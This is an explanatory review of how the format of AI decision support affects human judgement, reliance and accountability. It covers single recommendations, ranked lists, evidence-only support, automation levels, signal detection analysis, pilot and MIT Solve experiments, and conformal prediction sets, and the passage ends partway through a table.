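# One recommendation or several options: how the format of AI decision support affects human judgement and accountability

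## What distinguishes advice that names one action from advice that lays out several?

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to help a person make a decision but leaves the decision to them. Doctors use it for diagnoses, officials for emergencies, and shoppers for choosing a phone. It can offer a single recommendation, which names one action or answer, with or without an explanation. It can also offer presented alternatives, which are two or more actions or answers for the person to choose from. The format may affect the mistakes people make, the reasons they can give afterwards, and who has to answer for the result.

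Suppose a river town keeps flooding, and its council asks an AI system for help choosing between building a flood wall, restoring the wetlands upstream, and moving the most exposed households to higher ground. The system has the same flood records, maps and cost estimates in every case, and only what it shows on the screen differs.

A directive would read only "Build the flood wall". A gentler version might read "The flood wall is the recommended option, because it protects the most homes soonest". This is still a single recommendation, since the council sees one action and can only accept or reject it. A ranked list would put the wall first, the wetlands second and relocation third. An unranked list would show the same three options in alphabetical order.

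Evidence-only support would recommend nothing. If a councillor suspected that the wetlands could hold back a serious flood, the system would set out the evidence in the records for and against that view, and it would do the same for a colleague who favoured the wall. An option appraisal would show all three courses with their expected effects, trade-offs and assumptions, including what each costs, whom it protects, what the town gives up and how much rain the forecast allows for.

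Evidence-only support and option appraisals are easy to confuse because both give reasons and neither has to include a recommendation. Evidence helps people judge whether an answer is correct, such as whether the wetlands will hold the water, while an appraisal sets out what follows from an action. Two councillors who agree on every fact in an appraisal may still choose differently because one cares more about keeping the old quarter inhabited.

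In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) contrasts "recommend and defend" systems, which give a conclusion and then justify it, with "pre-conclusive" tools, which supply evidence and trade-offs and leave the conclusion to the person. Koon objects that explanations in the first approach mostly describe how the AI reached its answer, which does not necessarily help people reach their own.

### Three design choices

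The distinction between one recommendation and several options combines three features that a designer can set separately: how many options the screen shows, whether it marks one as best, and whether it gives reasons and assumptions.

| Format | Options shown | Marks one as best? | Reasons and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | One | Yes | None |
| Single recommendation with explanation | One | Yes | For the named action |
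| Ranked list | Several | Yes, by order | Optional |
| Unranked list | Several | No | Optional |
| Evidence-only support | Several, or whichever the person raises | No | For and against each answer |
| Option appraisal | Several | Optional | Effects, trade-offs and assumptions of each |

Commercial chatbots already combine these settings in different ways. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results), three times each. Among answers that named a product or brand, 79% of ChatGPT's stated a preference in the first person, compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. But 71% of ChatGPT's answers also grouped products by category, so at least half must have combined a personal pick with a grouped display. For between 27% and 40% of questions,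 depending on the system, the three answers differed on whether to call any product the best, so a shopper who asks twice may get two formats.

Design guidance also tends to combine the three settings. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to avoid showing too many options, put the most likely one first, consider selecting it by default, and briefly describe options that look alike. A designer who follows all of this is setting the number of options, the mark and some of the reasons all at once. If the first option is already selected, the screen is arguably closer to a single recommendation with a few alternatives underneath.

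The number of options can matter by itself. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) treats it as a separate variable and cites earlier theoretical work in which showing only one recommendation introduces substantial bias when users' preferences differ. For example, one phone cannot suit both a buyer who wants the best camera and a buyer who wants the longest battery life.

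Most experiments do not test these differences. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of empirical studies, found that most systems showed only the top prediction, and it listed six studies that offered alternatives. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports much the same: in most research, the AI still gives one prediction, sometimes with an explanation, which the user accepts or overrides. A systematic review, *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), found that simplistic patterns of interaction dominate, according to *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025).

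Many researchers who compare formats change two things at once. For example, one group might see only a recommendation, while another sees evidence for and against each answer but no recommendation. If the groups choose differently, researchers can't tell whether the missing recommendation or the added evidence was responsible.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used five conditions to get round this. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The first group worked without AI, the second saw a yes-or-no recommendation, and the third saw the recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. The fourth group could explore alternative interpretations alongside the recommendation, while the fifth explored evidence and uncertainty with no recommendation. Comparing the second and third groups shows the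 effect of adding the explanation and uncertainty cues, and comparing the fourth and fifth comes close to showing the effect of adding the recommendation. Because a yes-or-no question has only two answers, the experiment could not test the effect of showing more options.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on trauma care, tested three levels of AI support: none, a synthesis of the patient's information, and the synthesis plus a recommendation.

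### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restates a ten-level scale devised by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the system offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them down to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards it acts without consulting the person. It always reports the action afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts with no human involvement.

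On this scale a single recommendation is more automated than a list, even though the person makes the final decision in both cases. This makes sense up to a point, because if the council sees only the wall, something else has already ruled out relocation. A shortlist also rules out some options, which is why level 3 sits above level 2.

However, the six formats fit the scale only loosely. A ranked list of three narrows the options and suggests a favourite, so it belongs at both levels 3 and 4. The scale doesn't account for reasons and assumptions, so a bare list of three options gets the same number as a full appraisal of them. Evidence-only support has no obvious level. It fits better with another distinction that Parasuraman and colleagues drew, between four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it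 out. Evidence-only support automates much of the analysis but not the choice.

*Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, reproduces the ladder and adds a rule that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. This permits levels 1 to 4 but not level 5. The rule allows a single recommendation even for these tasks because it draws the line between suggesting an action and carrying it out.

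Newer clinical scales draw their lines in the same region. Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR) from November 2026, proposes five levels, which apply to a particular task and action within a workflow and not to a product as a whole:

- A0, informational support
- A1, advisory decision support
- A2, human-confirmed execution
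- A3, bounded delegated action
- A4, adaptive autonomous management

The level depends on who has authority to carry out the action and whether a human must authorise each case. A system moves from A1 to A2 when it prepares something executable, such as a medication order, that a clinician must explicitly approve before release. It moves from A2 to A3 when it may act without a human approving each case at the time. Liu uses a system's influence on the decision to describe the system, but not to set its level.

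By these criteria a single treatment recommendation and a full appraisal of four treatments would both normally count as A1. A screen that showed all four, each with an order ready for signature, would count as A2, although it offers the clinician more choice than the single recommendation does. Authority to act and number of options are separate matters, and a scale built on the first cannot settle questions about the second. (Medical device rules have their own ways of classifying such software.)

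*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also classifies mainly by delegated authority, and warns against treating a higher level as a better design. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, rejects single labels. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend or explain, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and remains accountable. This approach is more useful for comparing formats because it lists the recommendation as a separate item.

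### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance is what a person does with AI output, whereas trust is an attitude towards it, so someone may distrust a system and still follow it for lack of time. Over-reliance means following AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In the trauma-care experiment, there were 69 instances of under-reliance, in which a participant submitted an incorrect answer after the display had shown a correct recommendation.

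*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, discusses a weakness in simple counts of this kind. If an engineer already favours the wall and the system recommends it, their agreement doesn't show whether the engineer can tell good advice from bad. Many recent studies therefore record people's answers before and after the advice, and look at the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. One measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct answer. Another, relative self-reliance, is the share in which a person who started out right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, so their figures may not apply to engineers or surgeons.

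Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. The FAA standard divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person accepts the automation's output without cross-checking it, or despite contrary information. Automation bias can cause over-reliance, but the two are not the same. A doctor who follows a system with an excellent record, after a reasonable check, will occasionally accept wrong advice, and the tally counts this as over-reliance even though the doctor showed no bias.

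All of these definitions depend on there being one piece of advice to follow, so they are hard to apply when there are several. If a list of three diagnoses contains the right one and the doctor picks another from the list, it is unclear whether the doctor has followed the AI or rejected it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with panels of AI advisers, dealt with a similar problem by defining reliance as following the panel's majority. Evidence-only support offers no recommendation to follow. A reliance score therefore works quite well for comparing two versions of a single recommendation, but poorly for comparing a recommendation with an appraisal.

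### Accountability, responsibility, blame and liability

Four more terms concern what happens after the decision. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that the outcome is theirs. Blame is other people's judgement that someone is at fault. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means having to pay compensation.

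Felt responsibility, blame, the duty to justify a decision, and legal liability can fall on different people. Suppose a town builds a wall that an AI recommended and an engineer endorsed, and the wall fails. The engineer may feel little responsibility because they only agreed with the AI. Residents may blame the mayor. The engineer still has to justify the endorsement to the council, and a court may find the town or the builder liable. An experiment that measures one of these does not measure the others. For example, *More Isn't Always Better* included a survey question on whether responsibility for the outcome lay with the AI. The answers are evidence about felt responsibility, but they cannot show whom residents would blame or a court would hold liable. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks leave unclear how to allocate accountability when AI-supported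 action contributes to a patient's harm.

### Four measures for comparing the formats

Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out correct, is the most common measure; 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it. Measuring it requires a correct answer, which a diagnosis usually has. The town's choice depends partly on what residents value, so it has no correct answer in the same sense, and the 2021 survey cautions that performance may be a poor measure for subjective decisions. Most of the experiments in that survey used objective tasks, so most of its evidence is about decisions unlike the town's.

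The type of error matters because people who are equally accurate can make different mistakes. Suppose two inspectors each misjudge twelve levees out of a hundred. One passes ten weak levees and condemns two sound ones, and the other does the reverse. The first inspector's mistakes leave the town downstream at greater risk of flooding. Benk and Miller found a similar difference among five groups whose accuracy did not differ significantly. The groups that saw a recommendation required less evidence before answering yes than the group without AI did.

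Time is the simplest of the four to record, and richer formats often take longer. Participants in the same experiment averaged 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence only and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. That difference of about 20 seconds is trivial for a council with a year to decide but may matter in a trauma bay.

The last measure is whether the person can justify the decision by saying why they chose this option, what they turned down, and which assumptions would have to fail for the choice to be wrong. Someone who simply agreed with a correct recommendation can be right and still unable to do this. This may be the most informative measure available for the town, because years could pass before a flood tests the wall, and the council will have to explain its choice at the next public meeting.

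## How does a single recommendation change a person's judgement?

When the council's system recommends building the flood wall, the town's engineer has the same maps and flood records as before, plus the recommendation. If the system has usually been right, the recommendation deserves some weight. But it may also change how the engineer uses the maps and records. Researchers have suggested four ways this could happen: anchoring, a narrower search, a lower decision threshold, and a change in the question the engineer is trying to answer.

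Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to the first figure or answer a person sees. An engineer who reads the recommendation "wall" before opening the files may start from the wall and adjust too little for the problems they find. They might have started from the wetlands if they had read the files first.

A person who searches more narrowly examines fewer options. The engineer may check the wall's foundations thoroughly but never work out what relocation would cost. They can then miss a better plan even if every fact they collect about the wall is accurate.

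A lower decision threshold means saying yes on weaker evidence. An engineer who normally wants three independent estimates that a wall will hold might settle for two once the system has recommended approving the wall. A lower threshold leads to more yes answers, both right and wrong.

A recommendation can also change the question a person is answering, which is harder to see from outside. Benk and Miller distinguish "Is this a match?" from "Should I trust this output?" For an engineer assessing a wall, the equivalent questions would be "Will the wall hold?" and "Is the system reliable?" Soil samples help answer the first. The system's track record, its confidence score and the polish of its explanation all affect the engineer's answer to the second, and an engineer who is busy weighing them may spend little time on the soil.

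### Separating skill from caution

The lower threshold is the easiest of the four to measure, because psychologists already have a method for it, signal detection theory. The method separates how readily people say yes in yes-or-no judgements from how well they distinguish true cases from false ones.

Suppose an inspector is looking for weak levees. Calling a weak levee weak is a hit, and calling a sound levee weak is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of weak levees that the inspector calls weak. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound levees that the inspector calls weak. Two formulas use these rates:

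d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(69%) is about 0.5, Z(84%) is about 1, and Z(31%) is about −0.5.

The first measure, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is sensitivity. It is 0 for someone who calls sound levees weak as often as they call weak levees weak, and it rises as the gap between those two rates grows. The second measure, c, is the criterion, the decision threshold expressed as a number. It is 0 for someone who favours neither answer, positive for someone who needs a lot of evidence before saying yes, and negative for someone who says yes readily.

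Here are two inspectors who each examine 100 weak levees and 100 sound ones:

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Inspector B | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |

A and B are equally good at telling weak levees from sound ones, and their accuracy differs by only two points. But A condemns 31 sound levees and overlooks 31 weak ones, while B condemns 50 and overlooks 16. The town would therefore face quite different repair bills and flood risks with A than with B, which a measure of accuracy alone would barely show.

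### A threshold shift in a word puzzle

Benk and Miller used these two measures in their word-puzzle experiment, in which people judged whether a given theme was present in puzzles that contained misleading cues. The researchers generated the AI's output in advance with GPT-4 and calibrated it to be right 70% of the time. Each person did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without.

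Sensitivity, like accuracy, did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the threshold did. The group without AI had a c of about 1.16, and this is how far the other groups departed from it:

| What people saw | Change in c | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 | Yes |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 | Yes |
| Recommendation with alternative interpretations to explore | −0.21 | Yes |
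| Evidence only | −0.09 | No |

The recommendation lowered people's threshold even when they could explore alternative interpretations beside it. Their threshold fell by 0.21, compared with 0.19 for people who saw the recommendation alone. This is discouraging for designers who hope to cancel a recommendation's influence by adding alternatives. The largest shift was among people shown explanations and uncertainty cues, which designers often add to make people more careful.

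The result for evidence-only support is less certain. That group's threshold did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, but the comparisons are all with people without AI, so they do not show that evidence alone differs from a recommendation alone. The evidence-only group also spent the longest on each puzzle, and the extra time looking at the words may partly explain why its threshold did not differ significantly.

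Thresholds also fell between the training and test puzzles among people who saw the recommendation alone or with an explanation, with no similar fall among people who saw only evidence or had no AI. Benk and Miller suggest that the recommendation acts as a "moving anchor" that changes people's strategy as they watch the system work. This is plausible, but the five conditions did not test anchoring directly, because they did not vary whether people saw the recommendation before or after forming their own view.

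People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. However, their participants were members of the public recruited online, and the "experts" were those with knowledge relevant to a word game, so the finding may not carry over to forensic analysts or engineers.

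### When does a lower threshold do harm?

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and recommend designs that leave people's own evidence standards in place. Their proposal assumes that the unaided standard was good. People without a recommendation were very cautious (c = 1.16), and all the groups that saw one were less cautious but still cautious.

To roughly estimate the effect on accuracy, we can assume a sensitivity of 1, as for the two inspectors, and equal numbers of puzzles with and without the theme. Someone with a c of 1.16 would find about 25% of the real themes and raise false alarms on about 5% of the other puzzles. Someone with a c of 0.82, the level for a recommendation with an explanation, would find about 37% and raise false alarms on about 9%. On these assumptions, overall accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%, so the group with the largest "bias" would do slightly better.

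Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. It finds about 12 more real themes in every 100, but raises between four and five more false alarms in every 100 puzzles without a theme. It is therefore worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a miss. In a word game the two errors are equally bad. In a criminal investigation, Benk and Miller's motivating example, accusing an innocent person may well be more than three times as bad as overlooking a guilty one, in which case the lower threshold would do harm. For the levee inspector, a miss may be worse than a false alarm, because repairing a sound levee wastes money but passing a weak one can drown people.

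*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews experiments on quality control, medical images and military targets in which people moved their threshold for saying yes too little when the odds or payoffs changed, both with and without a yes-or-no aid. Designers therefore can't assume that users will correct for an interface that makes them too ready to say yes.

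Occasional copying of the AI could also explain Benk and Miller's result more simply. Suppose the AI reported 70% of the themes that were present and 30% of those that were absent, which is one way to be right 70% of the time. Its answers would then have a c of 0, far below people's 1.16. Someone who kept the unaided group's threshold on nine puzzles in ten and copied the AI on the tenth would have an overall c of about 0.99. That shift of −0.17 is nearly as large as the one for the recommendation alone, even though this person never accepted weaker evidence from the words themselves.

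On this account, recommendations move people's proportion of yes decisions towards the AI's. People would become more lenient if the AI recommended yes more often than they did, and stricter if it recommended yes less often. The experiment with 228 evaluators, described below, used an AI that was stricter than its users.

### Judging the advice instead of the case

Someone who asks "Should I trust this output?" is also solving a detection problem, but what they have to detect is good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models it this way for yes-or-no decisions. Here a hit means taking the AI's answer when the AI is right and the person was wrong. A false alarm means taking it when the AI is wrong and the person was right. The combined accuracy is then

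accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

where p_H is the person's accuracy alone, p_AI is the AI's accuracy, HR is the hit rate for advice and FAR is the false alarm rate for advice. The first part covers cases where both are right from the start. The second covers cases where the person is right and resists bad advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts good advice. The model assumes that the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent.

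Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 70% of the time. If the person judges advice as neutrally as Inspector A judged levees, accepting 69% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice when the two disagree, the pair is right 73.7% of the time. If the person accepts advice as readily as Inspector B condemned levees, the rates rise to 84% and 50%, and the pair is right 74.5% of the time. Leaning towards the AI helps slightly because the AI is more accurate. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 60%, the same lean lowers the pair's accuracy from 73.7% to 71.1%.

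So it can be quite sensible to ask whether to trust the output. *Beyond AI advice* finds that, when the AI is the more accurate of the two, leaning towards acceptance pays off more as people get better at telling good advice from bad. (The c in that model measures readiness to accept advice, so it is not comparable with Benk and Miller's c, which measures readiness to say that a theme is present.)

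Telling good advice from bad usually requires some independent view of the case. An engineer needs to have looked at the soil, not just the confidence score, to notice that the recommended wall stands on sand. If the engineer accepts every recommendation, the formula reduces to p_AI, which means the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* calls this extreme "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an algorithm's judgement as their own. This differs from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator to help with one's own reasoning.

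### What pilots did when the computer was wrong

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four simulated flights with bad weather ahead and asked them what the aircraft should do. Ten pilots had to sketch every new route themselves, while the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as each flight opened, but they could still sketch others or ask for more.

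The first flight gives the clearest evidence that pilots searched more narrowly when the computer generated routes. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Before deciding, four of the ten pilots who only sketched had drawn detailed routes both north and south of the storm, while none of the other 20 had. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine pilots chose the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Two of those who only sketched chose that route, and six kept further away.

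Layton and colleagues attributed this difference to the act of drawing, and thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for it. Pilots who sketched a route had to pick each next waypoint, so they zoomed in on the map. They could then see that one choice ran close to the forecast storm, which led them to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes, 18 looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and judged it fine. None of the routes was bad, so the narrower search did no harm on this flight.

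On the second flight, the computer's suggestion helped. Of the 20 pilots with computer help, 19 went north of a storm, while four of the ten who sketched their own routes went south, into headwinds that three of them had not checked. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one.

The third flight was designed so that the computer would be wrong. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed a route between two severe thunderstorm cells in Texas, where summer storms can grow quickly. One of the ten sketchers chose this route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. This pattern is consistent with suggestions misleading people, but the groups are so small that chance could easily explain the gap between one in ten and four in ten (a standard test gives a p-value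 of about 0.3). Layton and colleagues write that the design induced 40% of pilots to select a poor plan, but one sketcher in ten made the same choice without a suggestion, so the increase was at most 30 percentage points.

A narrower search can't explain the pilots' errors on this flight, because nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion explored more than one general direction in detail, compared with five of the sketchers. Several of them worked out a western route, noticed moderate turbulence late in the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's eastern route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots treated the suggestion as a fallback that the alternatives had to beat, and did not put it to the same test. This is close to anchoring, and it means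 that counting the options people looked at is not enough to show that they compared them fairly.

Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the suggested routes and miss a better one.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied how pilots respond to ice forming on an aircraft during its approach to landing. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display, and nine had a command display. A status display shows the aircraft's condition, while a command display gives the pilot a single recommendation for what to do about it.

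Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid at all, especially if they had command displays or the type of icing was unfamiliar. One likely reason command displays did more harm is that pilots can follow a command without working out a response themselves. A pilot given only a diagnosis still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis does not fit.

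Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition seems too strict. If correct commands help pilots more than correct status reports do, a command display that is wrong once in ten thousand flights could still be the safer choice. The experiment was also small, with nine pilots in each group. It compared displays that recommend an action with displays that don't, so it can't show whether pilots would do better with three suggested actions than with one.

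### What a written rationale adds

The largest of these experiments on real decisions took place at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 applications to a health competition and decide which should go forward. Seventy-two were Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students and recent graduates. Each person worked in two of three conditions: no recommendation, a pass-or-reject recommendation from GPT-4 on each of five criteria, or the same recommendations with a written rationale. (Everyone, including people with no recommendation, could open an AI-written summary of the application.)

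GPT-4 was stricter than the evaluators, recommending that 42% of the applications pass, while people without recommendations passed 68%. The pass rate fell to 62% when people saw a recommendation, and to 57% when they also saw a rationale. Here the AI made people more reluctant to say yes, the opposite of its effect in the word puzzle. This reversal is what one would expect if people move towards the AI's own proportion of yes and no answers.

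The balance between pass and fail recommendations depended on a pass mark that Lane and colleagues chose. GPT-4 gave each application a percentage score on each criterion, and they set the pass mark at 75% because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. They describe the figure as somewhat arbitrary. A lower mark would have produced more recommendations to pass and might have made evaluators more lenient.

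Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the experiment, describes the evaluators with AI as "more discerning". In signal detection terms, the pass rates show only that they were stricter, since someone who rejected applications at random could also have a low pass rate. Showing that they were more discerning would require evidence that they rejected the right applications.

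The effect of the rationale depended on the kind of criterion. For factual criteria, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, a GPT-4 recommendation to reject lowered the pass rate by 20 to 23 percentage points, and adding a rationale made no significant difference. For matters of opinion, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time, a recommendation to reject lowered the pass rate by 20.3 points without a rationale and 31.8 points with one. When GPT-4 recommended passing an application, the rationale had no extra effect. Solve's own people and the students responded to recommendations in much the same way overall.

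A likely explanation is that evaluators can check the application for a prototype but have nothing similar to check a judgement of quality against, so they may rely on a fluent rationale instead. Lane and colleagues point out that the rationale is not a record of how GPT-4 reached its verdict. GPT-4 generates the rationale in the same way as the verdict, and the rationale can sound convincing even when the verdict is wrong.

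The team found no sign that the rationale improved decisions by making people follow the AI more often. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper covering 3,002 decisions from the same experiment, reports that both groups with AI outperformed people without it, but that the rationale brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. A newer abstract appears in *Current Seminar*, a notice from the research group TECHNIS for a talk in November 2026. It reports that bare recommendations improved the quality of decisions, as measured against an independent expert benchmark, but that recommendations with rationales did not. Both versions report that the rationale increased compliance without improving quality, but they differ on whether people who read it still did better than people with no recommendation.

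According to the newer abstract, evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so turned down many more applications that the experts would have passed. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) gives the explanation from the latest version of the paper. People read the persuasive rationales instead of checking for themselves, so they made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly spots a flawed recommendation and decides against it.

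The benchmark is a set of expert opinions, and nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. But the two errors clearly have different consequences for Solve. A weak application that goes forward takes some of an outside reviewer's time, while a strong one that is screened out is lost to the competition for good, because no later reviewer has the chance to notice the mistake. In interviews after the experiment, several of Solve's staff asked for a screen that would show the AI's opinion only after they had formed their own. Lane and colleagues thought this could reduce the AI's influence, particularly on matters of opinion, but would take more time and effort for each application.

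## Are people more accurate when AI shows several candidate answers?

A list of candidate answers includes the right one more often than a single recommendation is right. For example, one AI model that sorted online comments by emotion ranked the right emotion first 67% of the time and in its top three 94% of the time. But someone reading the list still has to pick the right emotion, and may pick a wrong one when the model's first answer was correct. Whether lists make people more accurate depends on which effect is larger.

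Nearly all the experiments on this use questions with a correct answer, such as what a photograph shows, so they provide little evidence about choices like the town's.

### Fixed lists and conformal sets

The simplest prediction set is a top-k list, which always shows the k answers with the highest probabilities. A top-3 list has three answers whether the model gives the first one a probability of 99% or 35%, so its length doesn't depend on how uncertain the case is. To find its coverage, which is how often the list contains the right answer, a designer has to run the model on cases with known answers.

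With conformal prediction, the designer chooses the coverage first, and the length of the list varies from case to case to achieve it. Suppose the town's inspectors photograph damage to levees, and a model gives each possible cause a probability. The town wants lists that include the true cause at least 90% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version of the method, which has four steps:

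1. Collect calibration cases. The town gathers 99 photographs whose true causes engineers have confirmed, and which the model did not see in training.
2. Score each one. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. If the model gave it 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means the model did badly on that photograph.
3. Find the threshold. With an error rate of 10%, the town sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th. Suppose this score is 0.80.
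4. Build the list for a new photograph. The list includes every cause that would score 0.80 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.20.

Suppose the list includes every cause to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.20. For a blurry photograph, the model might assign 0.55 to seepage, 0.30 to an animal burrow and 0.15 to settling soil, so the list contains seepage and the burrow. For a clearer photograph, it might assign 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, so the list contains only seepage. If it assigns equal probabilities to six causes, each gets about 0.17 and the list is empty. A practical system therefore needs a rule for empty lists, such as showing every cause.

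The method works because, if the new photograph is the same sort of case as the 99 calibration photographs, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 scores. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true cause is on the list. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model needs longer lists to reach the same coverage.

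The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. If the calibration photographs all come from dry summers and the new ones come from the week after a flood, the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over many cases, not to each individual list. If three-quarters of the photographs were clear, lists could contain the true cause for 97% of the clear ones and only 70% of the blurry ones, and still average about 90%. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

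### Fixed length against varying length

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of list on 450 people recruited online. There were three tasks: naming everyday objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as an athlete or a company. Each person did one task, with either no help, a top-3 list or a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and did not show the model's probabilities or ranking. People could choose answers that were not on the list.

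On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-3 lists or no help. On emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists. People were also more accurate with top-3 lists than with no help on emotions and names, but the difference on objects was not significant. People with conformal sets were the fastest group on names, but differences in speed on the other two tasks were not significant.

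No group in this trial was given a single answer every time, so the trial can't show that lists are better than a recommendation. Some of its results support single answers. Conformal sets often contained just one label, and they helped most, compared with the other formats, when they did. The sets for objects averaged 1.68 labels, so at least 32% of them contained exactly one if none were empty. In those cases the conformal group effectively saw a single recommendation, while the top-3 group saw the same answer with two wrong ones beside it.

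A follow-up experiment supports this reading. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less finely tuned procedure, which raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Participants' accuracy fell to 56.9%. They were about as accurate as before on sets of the same size, but fewer sets had only one label.

People doing the emotion task read that there was a 92% probability that the answer was one of those listed, although 92% was the average for all the lists. Hullman and colleagues warn about this mistake. People chose from the conformal set 92% of the time. Lists could also make people less accurate where the model was weak. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these objects than people with no help.

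### How well do people have to choose?

The figures from this trial do allow a rough comparison with a single recommendation. Someone who always picks from the list can only be right when the list contains the right answer. Their accuracy is therefore

accuracy = coverage × r

where r is how often they pick correctly when the right answer is on the list. Someone who accepts every single recommendation is right exactly as often as the model's first answer. The list is better only if r is greater than the accuracy of the first answer divided by the coverage. For the conformal sets, this gives:

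| Task | First answer right | Coverage | Average labels per set | r needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 88.5% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 73.2% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 92.8% |

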